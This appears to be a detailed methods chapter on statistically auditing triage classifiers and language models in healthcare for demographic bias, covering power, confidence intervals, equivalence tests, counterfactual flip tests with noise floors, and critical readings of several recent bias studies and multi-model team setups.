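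An auditor can estimate in advance what an audit could detect. Power is the chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists, and 80% is a common target. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a 2026 paper on using models to grade other models, applies the standard rule that the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors. For a gap in miss rates:

standard error = √[m(1 − m)/n for Group A + m(1 − m)/n for Group B]

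The standard error of the gap is 4.1 points in the example, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 points or more. If the true gap were 10 points, an audit of this size would find a significant difference only about two times in three. Doubling Group B's urgent messages to 200 would reduce the detectable gap to between eight and nine points, while doubling Group A's to 1,600 would barely change it.

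The same rule gives the number of urgent messages an audit needs. The table assumes that Group A's true miss rate is 10%, both groups supply equal numbers of urgent messages, and 5% of Group B's messages are urgent.

| Group B's true miss rate | Urgent messages needed from each group | Total messages needed from Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 15% | 680 | 13,600 |
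| 12% | 3,800 | 76,000 |

Few individual practices could detect a five-point gap for a minority group, but a supplier with data from hundreds of practices could. The health body therefore has good reason to ask the supplier for the counts.

### Several texts from one patient

All these formulas treat each text as independent. If Group B's 100 urgent messages came from 50 patients who wrote twice each, a patient whose first message confused the classifier would probably confuse it again, and the second message would add less information. A rough correction divides the number of texts by:

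1 + (texts per patient − 1) × correlation between errors on the same patient's texts

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 messages provide about as much information as 67 independent ones. If Group A's messages all came from different patients, accounting for this correlation would widen the interval from 3–19 points to 2–21.

When patients send different numbers of messages, a bootstrap is easier. The auditor draws patients at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many patients as the original, then recalculates the gap between groups. After about 2,000 repeats, the range covering the middle 95% of the gaps is the 95% confidence interval. The auditor has to draw whole patients, with all their messages, because drawing single messages would treat messages from the same patient as independent.

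Published intervals sometimes look too narrow for this reason. In their bowel disease study, Stammers and colleagues had 1,612 patients but tested most of the prompted models on 2,510 rows of matched documents. The patient-level table gives one model, Mistral, an accuracy of 80.2% with an interval 3.1 points wide. That width is about right for 2,500 independent patients, but with 1,612 it would be nearly four points.

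### Many comparisons at once

Each comparison at the 5% level has a one-in-20 chance of producing a "significant" gap where none exists, and audits make many comparisons. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* compared three measures across age, ethnicity, first language, gender and 19 research sites, making 81 comparisons with the reference groups. About four of these would look significant by chance even if the model performed equally well for every group. The researchers calculated a bootstrap interval for every gap and attributed the widest intervals to small groups.

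The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In the worked example, the p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the true miss rates were equal) is 0.0027. The same gap is therefore significant if it was one of ten comparisons (threshold 0.005), but narrowly not significant if it was one of 20 (threshold 0.0025).

Cherian and Candès (2023) present a less blunt method in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They use a bootstrap to calculate limits on the performance gaps of many groups at once, and need only labelled texts that the developer did not use for training.

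Correcting for multiple comparisons makes an auditor less likely to accuse a supplier wrongly but more likely to miss real harm, which can be a bad trade-off in a safety audit. A better approach is to choose a few main comparisons before seeing the results, correct only for those, and treat any other gap as something to investigate. The auditor can test an unexpected gap for one group on fresh messages, where it is the only comparison and needs no correction.

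### Combined groups and very small ones

Four age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. The example's 900 urgent messages would average fewer than 23 per combination, and a group such as older Black women might have ten. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) cites surveys showing that auditors who ignore sampling uncertainty mistake random fluctuation for bias and overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

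More data is the best solution where it exists. Staff can label every message from the small group and only a fraction of the rest, instead of a random sample of all messages. After that, the auditor can pool messages from several years or several practices. Old messages are usable if the auditor reruns the current version of the classifier on them, but combining the original outputs of different versions would not measure the performance of any single version. The auditor should also check results for each practice, because a badly configured form at one practice could produce most of the gap in the pooled results.

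When no more data is available, a statistical model can use data from other groups to improve the estimate for a small group. Suppose the classifier missed three of ten urgent messages from older Black women. Those messages alone give a miss rate of 30%, with an interval from 11% to 60%. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, an assumption about the likely miss rate before seeing the group's own results. Suppose the prior carries the weight of 20 messages at the 10% miss rate seen in Group A, which adds two misses in 20. The estimate becomes five in 30, or 17%, with an interval from 6% to 32%. In practice, a hierarchical model uses data from all the groups to estimate how much weight to give the prior.

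The model's estimate is steadier only because it borrows data from other groups, assuming that the classifier's error rate for older Black women is similar to everyone else's. The audit is meant to test that assumption. If the classifier makes more errors for older Black women, borrowing will hide part of the difference. The report should therefore give the raw counts beside the model's estimate.

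*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes ordinary tests for large groups and Bayesian intervals for small combined ones. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian estimates may be more accurate, but prefers confidence intervals because they allow a clearer statistical and ethical judgement. An audit that has to persuade a sceptical board could report both kinds of interval with little extra work.

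Some groups are too small for these methods. If the classifier missed none of a group's ten urgent messages, its true miss rate could still be as high as 28%. A clinician should read all ten messages and check their scores, because any message that only just crossed the threshold is a warning sign that doesn't show up in the count of misses.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show equality

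Many reports would describe a result of four missed messages out of 20 as "no significant difference between ethnic groups". The interval of −2 to 32 points includes zero, but it also includes 30 points. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out, an ordinary significance test passes a model unless the data show a difference. A supplier can therefore improve its chances of passing by testing the model on fewer patients. With very large datasets, even trivial gaps become statistically significant.

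An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some margin. The classifier passes only if the data rule this out. In the procedure given in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), an auditor fixes the margin beforehand, calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

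With a margin of five points, four invented results show how the two tests can disagree:

| Missed in Group B | Missed in Group A | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 80 of 800 | −0.9 to 27.9 | No | Not shown |
| 20 of 100 | 80 of 800 | 4.0 to 17.5 | Yes | Not shown |
| 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | −3.5 to 4.4 | No | Yes |
| 240 of 2,000 | 800 of 8,000 | 0.7 to 3.4 | Yes | Yes |

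An ordinary test treats the results in the top and third rows alike, although only the third is reassuring. The bottom row shows a real gap that is smaller than the margin. Showing equivalence also takes a lot of data. Even if the classifier had missed ten of 100 in Group B, the same rate as in Group A, the interval would be −4.4 to 6.2 and the classifier would still not pass.

The auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since anyone who has seen an interval of −3.5 to 4.4 can choose a margin of five points and pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses margins calculated from the data to rule out larger effects, not to show equivalence, and reports one result with a very wide interval as inconclusive.

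Regulators' guidance gives some margins for insurance pricing, but British equality law sets none for classifiers, so clinicians and patients have to decide how large a gap in error rates they could tolerate. It helps to express the margin as a number of missed messages. If Group B sends 100 urgent messages a year, a gap of five percentage points means five more missed. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* checks whether intervals for gaps in error rates fall within a tolerance band set in advance. That is a better method than most suppliers use, but a health body should set its own band rather than accept the supplier's.

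### Adjusting for case mix

Reweighting both groups to the same mix of clear and vague messages, as in the earlier example, adjusts for one factor. A regression model can adjust for several at once, but with 20 misses in Group B it can reliably adjust for one or two at most.

Adjusting for how clearly messages are worded can reveal a gap as well as shrink one. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of Group A's clearly worded urgent messages and 30% of its vague ones, but 10% and 40% of Group B's. If 60% of Group A's urgent messages are vague and a third of Group B's are, both groups have an unadjusted miss rate of 20%, even though the classifier does worse for Group B on both kinds of message.

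Adjusting for a factor can clarify a gap between groups or hide a harm, depending on the factor. Adjusting for age is usually sensible. If Group B is younger and the classifier makes more errors on messages about babies, comparing patients of the same age shows whether ethnicity makes any further difference. But if the classifier misses Group B's emergencies because many of these patients write in a second language, adjusting for fluency in English will make the gap disappear from the results even though the patients are still harmed. Adjusting for the practice where a patient is registered hides harm in the same way if Group B's practices have the worst online forms.

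Chakradeo and colleagues note that performance gaps between groups may come from biology, society, data or the algorithm, and can lead to unequal outcomes whatever their cause. An auditor who adjusts for a factor should therefore be able to explain why a patient harmed through it would have no grounds for complaint, which nobody could do for fluency in English.

### The Southampton bowel disease study

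The study by Stammers and colleagues is one of the few published British audits of this kind, and it is more open than most because its code and models are free to download. The team randomly selected 2,800 suspected cases of inflammatory bowel disease at University Hospital Southampton. They could link endoscopy reports to tissue reports for 1,612 of these patients, and could add clinic letters for all but 89 of those. Junior doctors reviewed the records, and a consultant rechecked every linked document, counting "possible" disease as no disease.

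Five of the 15 methods were older techniques, such as keyword rules and word counts, five were fine-tuned language models and five were prompted language models. The researchers randomly assigned 1,128 patients to training and 484 to testing, so that no patient's letters appeared in both sets. They compared flag rates and the share of cases caught by sex, age, ethnicity and deprivation. The fixed cut-offs, described earlier, were a difference of 0.1 or a ratio of flag rates outside 0.8 to 1.25.

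| Characteristic | Best locally trained models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Flagged women 10 to 13 points less often | No bias reported |
| Age | Little difference in cases caught (0 to 5 points) | Cases caught differed by 11 to 22 points |
| Deprivation | Flagged wealthier patients 11 to 17 points less often | Mostly flagged wealthier patients less often; cases caught differed by 2 to 17 points |
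| African ethnicity | Flagged African patients 13 to 26 points less often | Slight bias in most; one model flagged African patients 13 points less often |

The keyword rules showed no particular bias, but they flagged nearly everyone. One of them correctly rejected only 8% of patients without the disease.

The article gives no confidence intervals for these gaps. If about half of the 484 patients were women, a 10-point gap between the sexes would have an interval of roughly 3 to 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This does not show that the models overlooked sick women. DistilBERT, the best model overall, missed only 11 patients with the disease. Even if all 11 were women, that would lower the flag rate for women by less than five points. The rest of the gap must come from the disease being less common among the women tested, or from the model wrongly flagging more healthy men.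 Checking whether the share of cases caught differed between the sexes by at least 0.1 could not have shown whether the model overlooked sick women, because 11 misses are too few to produce a difference that large.

The researchers attribute the gap by deprivation to real differences in how common the disease is. Those differences could explain unequal flag rates, but they do not explain why the share of cases caught by some prompted models differed by up to 17 percentage points between deprivation groups, because that share is calculated only among patients who have the disease.

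The article contradicts itself about age. It first describes the prompted models as biased against older patients, citing differences of 0.105 to 0.215 in the share of cases caught. A few sentences later, it cites the same figures as evidence that these models catch more cases in older patients. It suggests that this shows greater intelligence, because the disease was somewhat more common at ages 60 to 70 than at 20 to 30. The correct reading depends on which age group's figure the researchers subtracted from the other's, which the article does not report.

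Ethnicity is the weakest comparison. The researchers labelled 9,311 documents to make sure they had enough data, but the test set included only nine African patients, and they acknowledge that this makes the result hard to trust. Changing one patient's label moves the group's flag rate by 11 points, which is more than the cut-off. If seven of the nine had the disease and a model's true miss rate was 3% for every ethnic group, the model would still miss at least one of the seven about one time in five, and the audit would then report bias.

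The study defines its ratios so that a value above 1 means a model flagged the disadvantaged group more often. The ratios for African patients are 1.23 to 1.27, which contradicts the differences in flag rates. The ratios for deprivation have the same problem, so the researchers probably divided the rates the other way round. The text also reports 351 test patients with the disease and 133 without, but DistilBERT's percentages fit 366 and 118.

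Conclusions about bias also changed between versions. In the preprint, *From Rule-Based to DeepSeek R1* (Stammers, Gwiggner and colleagues, 2025), the researchers counted microscopic colitis, a related condition, as bowel disease and called the prompted models the most biased. After they removed those patients, the final article described bias as a significant problem for every effective type of model. The model's download page, *Model Card for Distil_IBD_BERT* (Stammers), omits the doubts about ethnicity and says the model is "known to be biased against non-white patients, women and the wealthy". This is a cautious warning to users, but nine patients are too few to support it.

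Fixed cut-offs without intervals are common elsewhere. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, a study from an Australian hospital, also accepts ratios from 0.80 to 1.25. It divides the lowest group figure by the highest, so the ratio can never exceed 1 and the upper limit has no effect.

### Perfect scores from a handful of patients

A classifier tested on a small group can look perfect as easily as it can look biased. *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* (Saquand, Naderalvojoud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that finds four types of symptom in the notes of cancer patients at Stanford. Its average F1 score on 106 test patients was 0.68, but its score was 1.00 for Black patients, patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and the "other" ethnic group.

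The table of results gives no group sizes. In the full cohort of 1,753 patients, 67 were Black and 71 were recorded as having Medicaid, so a test set of 106 would include about four of each. Only 12 patients in the cohort were recorded as neither Hispanic nor non-Hispanic, so the perfect score for "other" may well be based on one person.

The researchers tested nine characteristics without adjusting for multiple comparisons. They found significant differences for two, ethnic group (p = 0.02) and the number of symptom types a patient had (p = 0.04). Neither would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.0056. The score was 0.73 for women and 0.61 for men. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07) but is worth testing in a larger sample.

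Saquand and colleagues also report "performance parity" across cancer types because the differences were not significant (p = 0.7). The scores ranged from 0.46 for head and neck cancer to 0.99 for skin cancer. With 106 patients across ten cancer types, the test was unlikely to detect even a gap that large, so its result is not evidence of parity.

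## Testing whether a change of stated identity changes the label

Comparisons of error rates are unreliable when a group has very few patients. A counterfactual test needs no patients from the group, because it compares the labels a classifier gives two versions of one text that differ only in the patient's stated or implied identity. Differences in illness or writing style between groups therefore cannot affect the result, and auditors do not have to decide on the correct label first.

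Auditors usually report the flip rate, the share of text pairs whose two labels differ. This can be badly misleading on its own, because many language models sometimes label the same text differently on a second run. Auditors therefore also need the noise floor, the share of labels that change when the same text is run again.

### A procedure for the test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a triage classifier treats women's and men's messages alike.

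1. Draw about 1,000 real messages, each from a different patient, and include plenty of borderline ones. A request for a repeat prescription is routine whoever sends it, so clear cases rarely flip.
2. Write two versions of each message that differ only in the patient's sex. Change names, titles and pronouns to match, and change the sex field too if the classifier reads one.
3. Run each version several times with the settings the practice uses. Mix the versions in random order, so that any change at the supplier's end affects both alike.
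4. Calculate the noise floor for each version. Five runs of a message make ten pairs of runs. If the classifier flags the message in four of the five runs, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the noise for that message is 40%.
5. Take one run of each version, count the flips, and record which version got the less urgent label.
6. Have a clinician read the messages that flipped.

The direction of the flips matters more than their total. Suppose the noise floor is 5% and the flip rate is 6%, or 60 of the 1,000 messages. If the woman's version got the less urgent label in 42 of the flips and the man's in only 18, something other than noise is affecting the labels, because noise alone would give about 30 each. The exact McNemar test treats each flip as a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. A net 24 women in every 1,000 get a less urgent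 label because of their sex. The test cannot reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six flips, even if all of them go the same way.

### Edits that change the medicine

A counterfactual test is valid only if the two patients should get the same label. Changing "woman" to "man" in a message about bleeding in pregnancy produces nonsense. In a message about lower abdominal pain, the same change produces a plausible text but alters the possible causes of the pain, which is worse because the problem is easier to miss. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, excluded obstetric patients from the start and did not swap the sex in 22 other cases involving conditions such as prostate or ovarian problems.

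Age is the hardest characteristic to test this way because it often affects urgency. The auditor can make a small change, such as from 39 to 41, which should hardly ever alter the label. Pregnancy is relevant to so many symptoms that the auditor can seldom assume the label should stay the same when it is added or removed. Religion and sexual orientation seldom affect the urgency of an injury such as a sprained ankle. Adding a disability needs more thought, because a patient who cannot easily call for help may rightly get priority.

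Before anyone sees the results, clinicians should identify the combinations of characteristic and decision where a difference could be medically defensible. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists these combinations in advance and excludes them from any claim of bias.

The wording of the edit can also cause flips. If one version says "a Black man" and the other just "a man", the texts differ in length as well as in stated race. A better comparison is "a Black man" with "a white man". Bellibatlu and colleagues' test software also includes a version with a meaningless attribute and one with a rare word, so that a tester can see whether any odd phrase would change the answer.

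### How much models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues set out to measure noise, and they make no claim about bias. Their software, FairMedAgent, took language models through a series of clinical decisions, from triage to follow-up, for 16 invented patients. They ran each case ten times on most models, with the same patient description each time.

Their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 8.7% of the paired runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution over controlled drugs, for which the researchers gave it no criteria. The figures for single decisions are imprecise because there were only 16 patients. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the model's size nor its maker predicted it. A flip rate of 10% could therefore be a cause for concern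 in one classifier but entirely noise in another.

How much a model's answers vary between identical runs depends heavily on its settings. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models running on the researchers' own computer gave the same answers every time, and the fourth gave different answers in 2.7% of comparisons. A model on an outside company's servers still changed 2.3% of its answers. Taking the majority answer from five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise. An auditor should use majority answers only if the health body does so in practice. Otherwise the audit tests a more consistent classifier than the one used for patients.

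A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is not reassuring either. For a yes-or-no label, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in the probability of a flag)²

Suppose a classifier flags a borderline message 40% of the time when it comes from a woman and 60% of the time when it comes from a man. Two runs on the same version will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), which is the noise floor. Runs on different versions will disagree 52% of the time, which is the flip rate. The flip rate is only four percentage points above the noise floor, even though the chance of a flag differs by 20 points between the two versions.

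Measuring the noise on only one version can hide an effect. If the classifier flags the original message 50% of the time and the edited one 90% of the time, two runs on the original give different labels 50% of the time (the noise floor), and so do a run on the original and a run on the edited version (the flip rate). The procedure above therefore repeats both versions and counts flips in each direction. Counting by direction can still miss bias when effects cancel out, for example if a classifier favours women with headaches and men with back pain, so the auditor should also check the main types of complaint separately.

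### EQUITRIAGE: five models and 18,714 emergency cases

Young and Matthews built 9,368 short case descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department. Each included the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and medicines, and an invented first name. For 9,346 of them, they wrote a second version with the opposite sex and a new name typical of the same racial group, which brought the total to 18,714. Five models then assigned each description a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, under each of four prompts. This produced 374,275 usable answers.

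The table gives the flip rate for each prompt. The figure in brackets is the number of flips in which the woman's version got the less urgent level, divided by the number in which the man's did.

| Model | Standard prompt | Name, age and sex removed | Told to ignore demographics | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (2.15) | 11.9% (1.00) | 11.3% (2.12) | 57.5% (1.35) |
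| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (1.34) | 0.5% (1.22) | 11.7% (1.10) | 11.6% (1.00) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (1.11) | 4.8% (0.99) | 38.1% (0.80) | 46.9% (0.86) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (0.92) | 13.5% (0.93) | 34.3% (1.05) | 46.9% (1.04) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (0.92) | 63.5% (0.99) | 48.9% (0.96) | 63.9% (0.90) |

With the standard prompt, flip rates ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% across the five models. Young and Matthews had decided beforehand to treat rates under 5% as random variation, so they concluded that all five were sensitive to the patient's sex. But they reran identical texts on only one model, Gemini, where two of 499 labels (0.4%) changed.

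The study's own results give a rough noise floor, which is how often a label flips when the two texts are the same. Removing the name, age and sex makes the two versions of a case identical, so any remaining flips are noise. Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano flipped much less often on these identical texts, so the identity edits did change some of their labels. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often as they did when the identity details differed, or more often, so their overall flip rates are not evidence of sensitivity to sex. This floor is imperfect because a model may label the shorter text less consistently.

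The direction of the flips is still evidence of bias in DeepSeek. DeepSeek gave the less urgent level to the woman's version in about eight pairs out of 100 and to the man's in about four, a ratio of 2.15 (95% interval 1.90 to 2.44). The imbalance disappeared when the texts were identical.

That net difference is a better guide than the ratio, because noise adds flips in both directions and pulls the ratio towards 1, which makes the bias look smaller. When DeepSeek reasoned step by step, its net difference roughly doubled, to nearly nine pairs in 100, even though its ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35. Gemini and Nemotron both have a net difference of slightly under two pairs in 100, against women for Gemini and against men for Nemotron, although the ratios make Gemini look more biased.

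Overall figures also hide larger differences within particular groups of patients. Among chest pain cases, DeepSeek gave the woman's version the less urgent level 91 times and the man's version 10 times. Gemini showed no disadvantage for women under 45, but for patients aged 65 and over it gave the woman's version the less urgent level about twice as often as the man's.

### What changing the prompt did

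Removing identity worked best for Gemini. Its flip rate fell almost to its noise floor, and its agreement with the levels that hospital staff had assigned fell only slightly. Agreement also fell for the other models, and Nemotron's weighted kappa dropped from 0.44 to 0.21. Some of that loss may come from removing age, which staff have good reason to consider. A health body that tries this remedy should also test a version that keeps age.

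Telling the models to ignore demographics had no consistent effect. It reduced Gemini's imbalance without reducing accuracy and barely changed DeepSeek's. Mistral's flip rate nearly tripled and GPT-4.1-Nano's nearly quadrupled. Young and Matthews interpret this as greater sensitivity to sex, but nobody reran identical texts with that prompt, so much of the increase could be random variation. GPT-4.1-Nano did develop a new imbalance against men.

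Step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement with staff for all five models and raised the flip rate for four. Gemini's flip rate stayed level only because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, and a classifier that gives nearly everyone the same label will rarely change it when the stated identity changes. The researchers tried one such prompt, so another might do better.

Young and Matthews also tested changes to the patient's sex and name separately. For DeepSeek, changing only the word for the patient's sex produced an imbalance (1.57), but changing only the name, to another of the same sex, did not (1.02). Their Gemini results are harder to trust because they ran these extra versions on a different company's servers from the originals. Whichever detail they edited, 18% to 19% of labels changed, more than when they changed both details in the main test, and the change of server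 may well have caused many of those flips.

### Equal averages and unstable labels

Suppose a classifier moves 100 women down a level because of their sex and moves 100 other women up for the same reason. The share of women it flags hardly changes, so comparing group averages would not reveal that the labels of 200 women depended on their sex. Equal treatment on average and stable labels for individuals are different properties, and Young and Matthews found models that had only one of them.

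DeepSeek is the clearest case, because it had the strongest bias against women in the paired test but would have passed an audit that looked only at group figures. With the standard prompt, the share of patients it placed in the two most urgent levels differed between women and men by only 2.4 percentage points, within the researchers' five-point limit. Among patients at the same level, the share whom the hospital admitted differed between the sexes by at most 1.3 points, so the levels meant nearly the same thing for both. A health service could not rely on these averages to answer a claim of direct discrimination from a woman whose chest pain got a lower priority than a man's.

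A classifier that does not use sex at all will still flag more men than women if more of the men are seriously ill.

### The pain audit: names, labels and a null result

The same researchers later studied decisions about pain relief in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), using repeated runs and several names per group. They first tested four models on six invented emergency cases. They then tested 24 setups of 17 models on the same cases, and 17 of those setups on another 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman from each of four racial groups, with the identity either stated or implied by a name. Results for the other identities were always compared with those for a white man.

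In their pilot, two of the four models copied the patient's own pain score every time the case included it. Texts that include this score cannot reveal bias in how those models judge pain, because the models copy the score instead of judging.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger study remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Changing the patient's identity altered answers about as often as asking the same question again did, with a median difference of half a percentage point more. Six comparisons remained significant under a milder correction that counted only the tests within one model, and all six favoured Black patients. In these, the models either rated Black patients' pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher on a ten-point scale or offered them an opioid about ten percentage points more often.

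All six appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race rather than implying it through a name. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that models have learned to respond carefully when race is mentioned explicitly. If so, an audit that only states race explicitly could measure this learned caution and miss how the classifier treats messages in which a name, such as Lakisha or Jamal, implies race.

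A name may affect a model's ratings for reasons other than the race it signals. Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but almost all of the difference came from patients named Greg Baker. Patients named Todd Walsh, the other name used for white men, got much the same ratings as everyone else. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they could have mistaken the effect of that name for a racial difference.

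The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain scores, where all but one of the 238 differences on the clinician's cases were shown to be smaller than a quarter of a point. It is weaker for opioids, because the study could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points between identities in the first four models. Also, nine of the 17 setups offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often.

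The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. On the same cases, one model recommended the high dose for the white man in 6% of answers and another in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3 running on different systems differed by about a quarter in how often they chose the high dose. A supplier's test of one setup therefore does not cover another. Cost is not much of a reason to avoid repeating the test, since Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services.

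### Rereading earlier audits

The best-known earlier audit is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, and varied the patient's social and demographic description. Across 1.7 million answers, they reported systematic differences in the urgency, scans and mental health referrals that the models recommended.

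To check for noise, they ran 100 cases five times and found no significant differences between the repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that this shows the averages were stable, but not how often individual answers changed. If 50 patients get a more urgent answer on the second run and 50 others get a less urgent one, the average can stay the same.

The newer work on noise does not overturn the average differences that Omar and colleagues found between groups, because random changes do not favour one group across thousands of cases. But it limits what anyone can conclude about a particular patient from a single answer. The results on pain also give reason to doubt that stated labels predict how models treat patients whose identity is only implied.

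Audits that rely on a flip rate without a noise floor call for more scepticism. The flip rate includes noise as well as the effect of identity, so it is best treated as an upper limit on that effect. A reported rate of 12% means that changing the identity altered the chance of a given label by at most 12 percentage points on average, and perhaps not at all. If the researchers published the direction of each flip, a reader can often work out a more useful result from the same data.

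### Teams of models

Some systems have several models discuss a case before settling on an answer, in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether such discussion removes bias. They inserted the patient's race into 120 real emergency cases, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of a model triaged each case separately, then read some of the others' answers and revised their own over two rounds. A final step combined the five answers.

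Wang and colleagues tried five models and four arrangements of who could read whose answers. In all 20 combinations, the Black version of the patient got more urgent triage on average. The gaps were small, from 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. The largest is equivalent to moving about seven patients in 100 by one level. The researchers did not measure a noise floor, but noise would not easily explain a gap in the same direction every time. With Llama 3.3, all 70 flips in the teams' final decisions favoured the Black version, although many of these were repeats of the same cases.

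One case shows how discussion can hide a difference. A man had a fever two days after a medical procedure. All five copies of the model put the white version at level 3. For the Black version, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers. Each record ends in unanimous agreement on a defensible answer, so someone reviewing either one alone would see nothing wrong. The researchers also asked two of the models for their reasons, and none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race.

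Removing the patient's race from the final step, or adding an instruction to be fair there, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the earlier answers already reflected the patient's race. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. The simplest remedy was to give all five copies a text that never mentioned race, which made a gap impossible and barely affected accuracy. However, real notes may still contain other clues to the patient's race.

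The title is only partly right in suggesting that checks on individual models miss bias. Working alone, the models already changed their triage in 6.2% to 10.6% of race swaps, mostly in favour of the Black version, so a counterfactual test of a single model could have caught the problem. Comparisons of accuracy missed it because accuracy was nearly equal for the two versions, and reviews of one version at a time also missed it. Wang and colleagues found one difference that appeared only during discussion, a tendency to order more scans for men, but it had disappeared by the final decision.

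A health body that uses several models should still test the complete system, because for every model there was at least one arrangement in which discussion did not narrow the gap. Using models from different makers does not guarantee that the gap will close, since a team of five different models also favoured the Black version in all three runs, although by less than most of the other teams.

### When a summary feeds the classifier

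The same advice applies when one model summarises a record and another classifies the summary. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) examined the summarising step, using care records for 617 older people from a London council and a copy of each record with the person's gender swapped. Llama 3 summarised both versions alike. Google's Gemma produced summaries that emphasised health problems more for men and more often understated women's needs.

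Rickman did not test a classifier, but one that used only Gemma's summaries to identify people who need a care visit could flag more men than women with the same needs. A counterfactual test that changes the stated gender in the summaries could miss this, because the classifier might treat summaries that differ only in gender the same way. To detect the bias, the auditor has to change the gender in the original record, then run both the summarisation and the classification again.

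### Which label was wrong

A flip proves that at least one of two identical cases got a worse label than it should have, unless the difference is medically justified or just noise, but it does not identify which one. In the study of model teams, all five models tended to rate patients as less urgent than hospital staff had. Moving Black patients up a level brought some closer to the staff's decision, and for four of the five models the errors were slightly smaller for the Black version. A developer who removed the gap by moving Black patients down would have made the triage worse. To find out which label to correct, clinicians need to read the text with the identity removed and judge the urgency themselves.

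Passing this test also does not replace measuring error rates on real labelled texts, because an edited text keeps the original writer's words. Adding "I have aphasia" to a fluent message tests whether the classifier reacts to the word "aphasia", but not whether it can recognise an emergency in "arm gone again. cant. since breakfast".

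## Auditing human review and monitoring the tool in use

A patient's place in the queue depends on the classifier's label and what staff do with it. A receptionist may notice that the classifier has labelled an emergency as routine and correct the label, or may accept it without much thought. An auditor therefore has to examine the final decision as well as the label. Human review can remove a gap between groups, leave it or widen it, depending on which messages reach a person and how well that person corrects the errors in each group.

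In the worked example, the classifier missed 80 of Group A's 800 urgent messages and 20 of Group B's 100. The table shows how different patterns of correction would change the result.

| What reviewers do | Group A: still missed | Group B: still missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the labels | 80 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 10 points |
| Correct half of the misses in both groups | 40 (5%) | 10 (10%) | 5 points |
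| Correct half of Group A's and three-quarters of Group B's | 40 (5%) | 5 (5%) | None |
| Correct three-quarters of Group A's and a quarter of Group B's | 20 (2.5%) | 15 (15%) | 12.5 points |

In the bottom row, reviewers prevent 65 of the 100 misses, but urgent messages from Group B are now six times as likely as Group A's to be missed, up from twice as likely. This could easily happen if Group B's patients use phrases that neither the classifier nor the staff recognise.

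### What to measure at the review stage

For each group, the auditor needs:

- the share of messages that a person reads, both among all messages and among those the classifier got wrong;
- the correction rate, which is the share of the classifier's errors that reviewers put right;
- the share of correct labels that reviewers change to wrong ones;
- the miss rate and false alarm rate after review;
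- the time from the patient sending the message to somebody acting on it.

The first three explain the miss rate after review:

miss rate after review = m × (1 − s × c) + (1 − m) × d

Here m is the classifier's miss rate, s is the share of missed urgent messages that a person reads in time, c is the share of those that the reader corrects, and d is the share of correctly flagged urgent messages that staff downgrade to routine. Suppose staff read half of the missed messages in time, correct 60% of those and downgrade 5% of the correct flags. Group B's miss rate falls from 20% to 18%, but Group A's rises from 10% to 11.5%, because Group A had fewer misses to correct and more correct flags that staff could downgrade.

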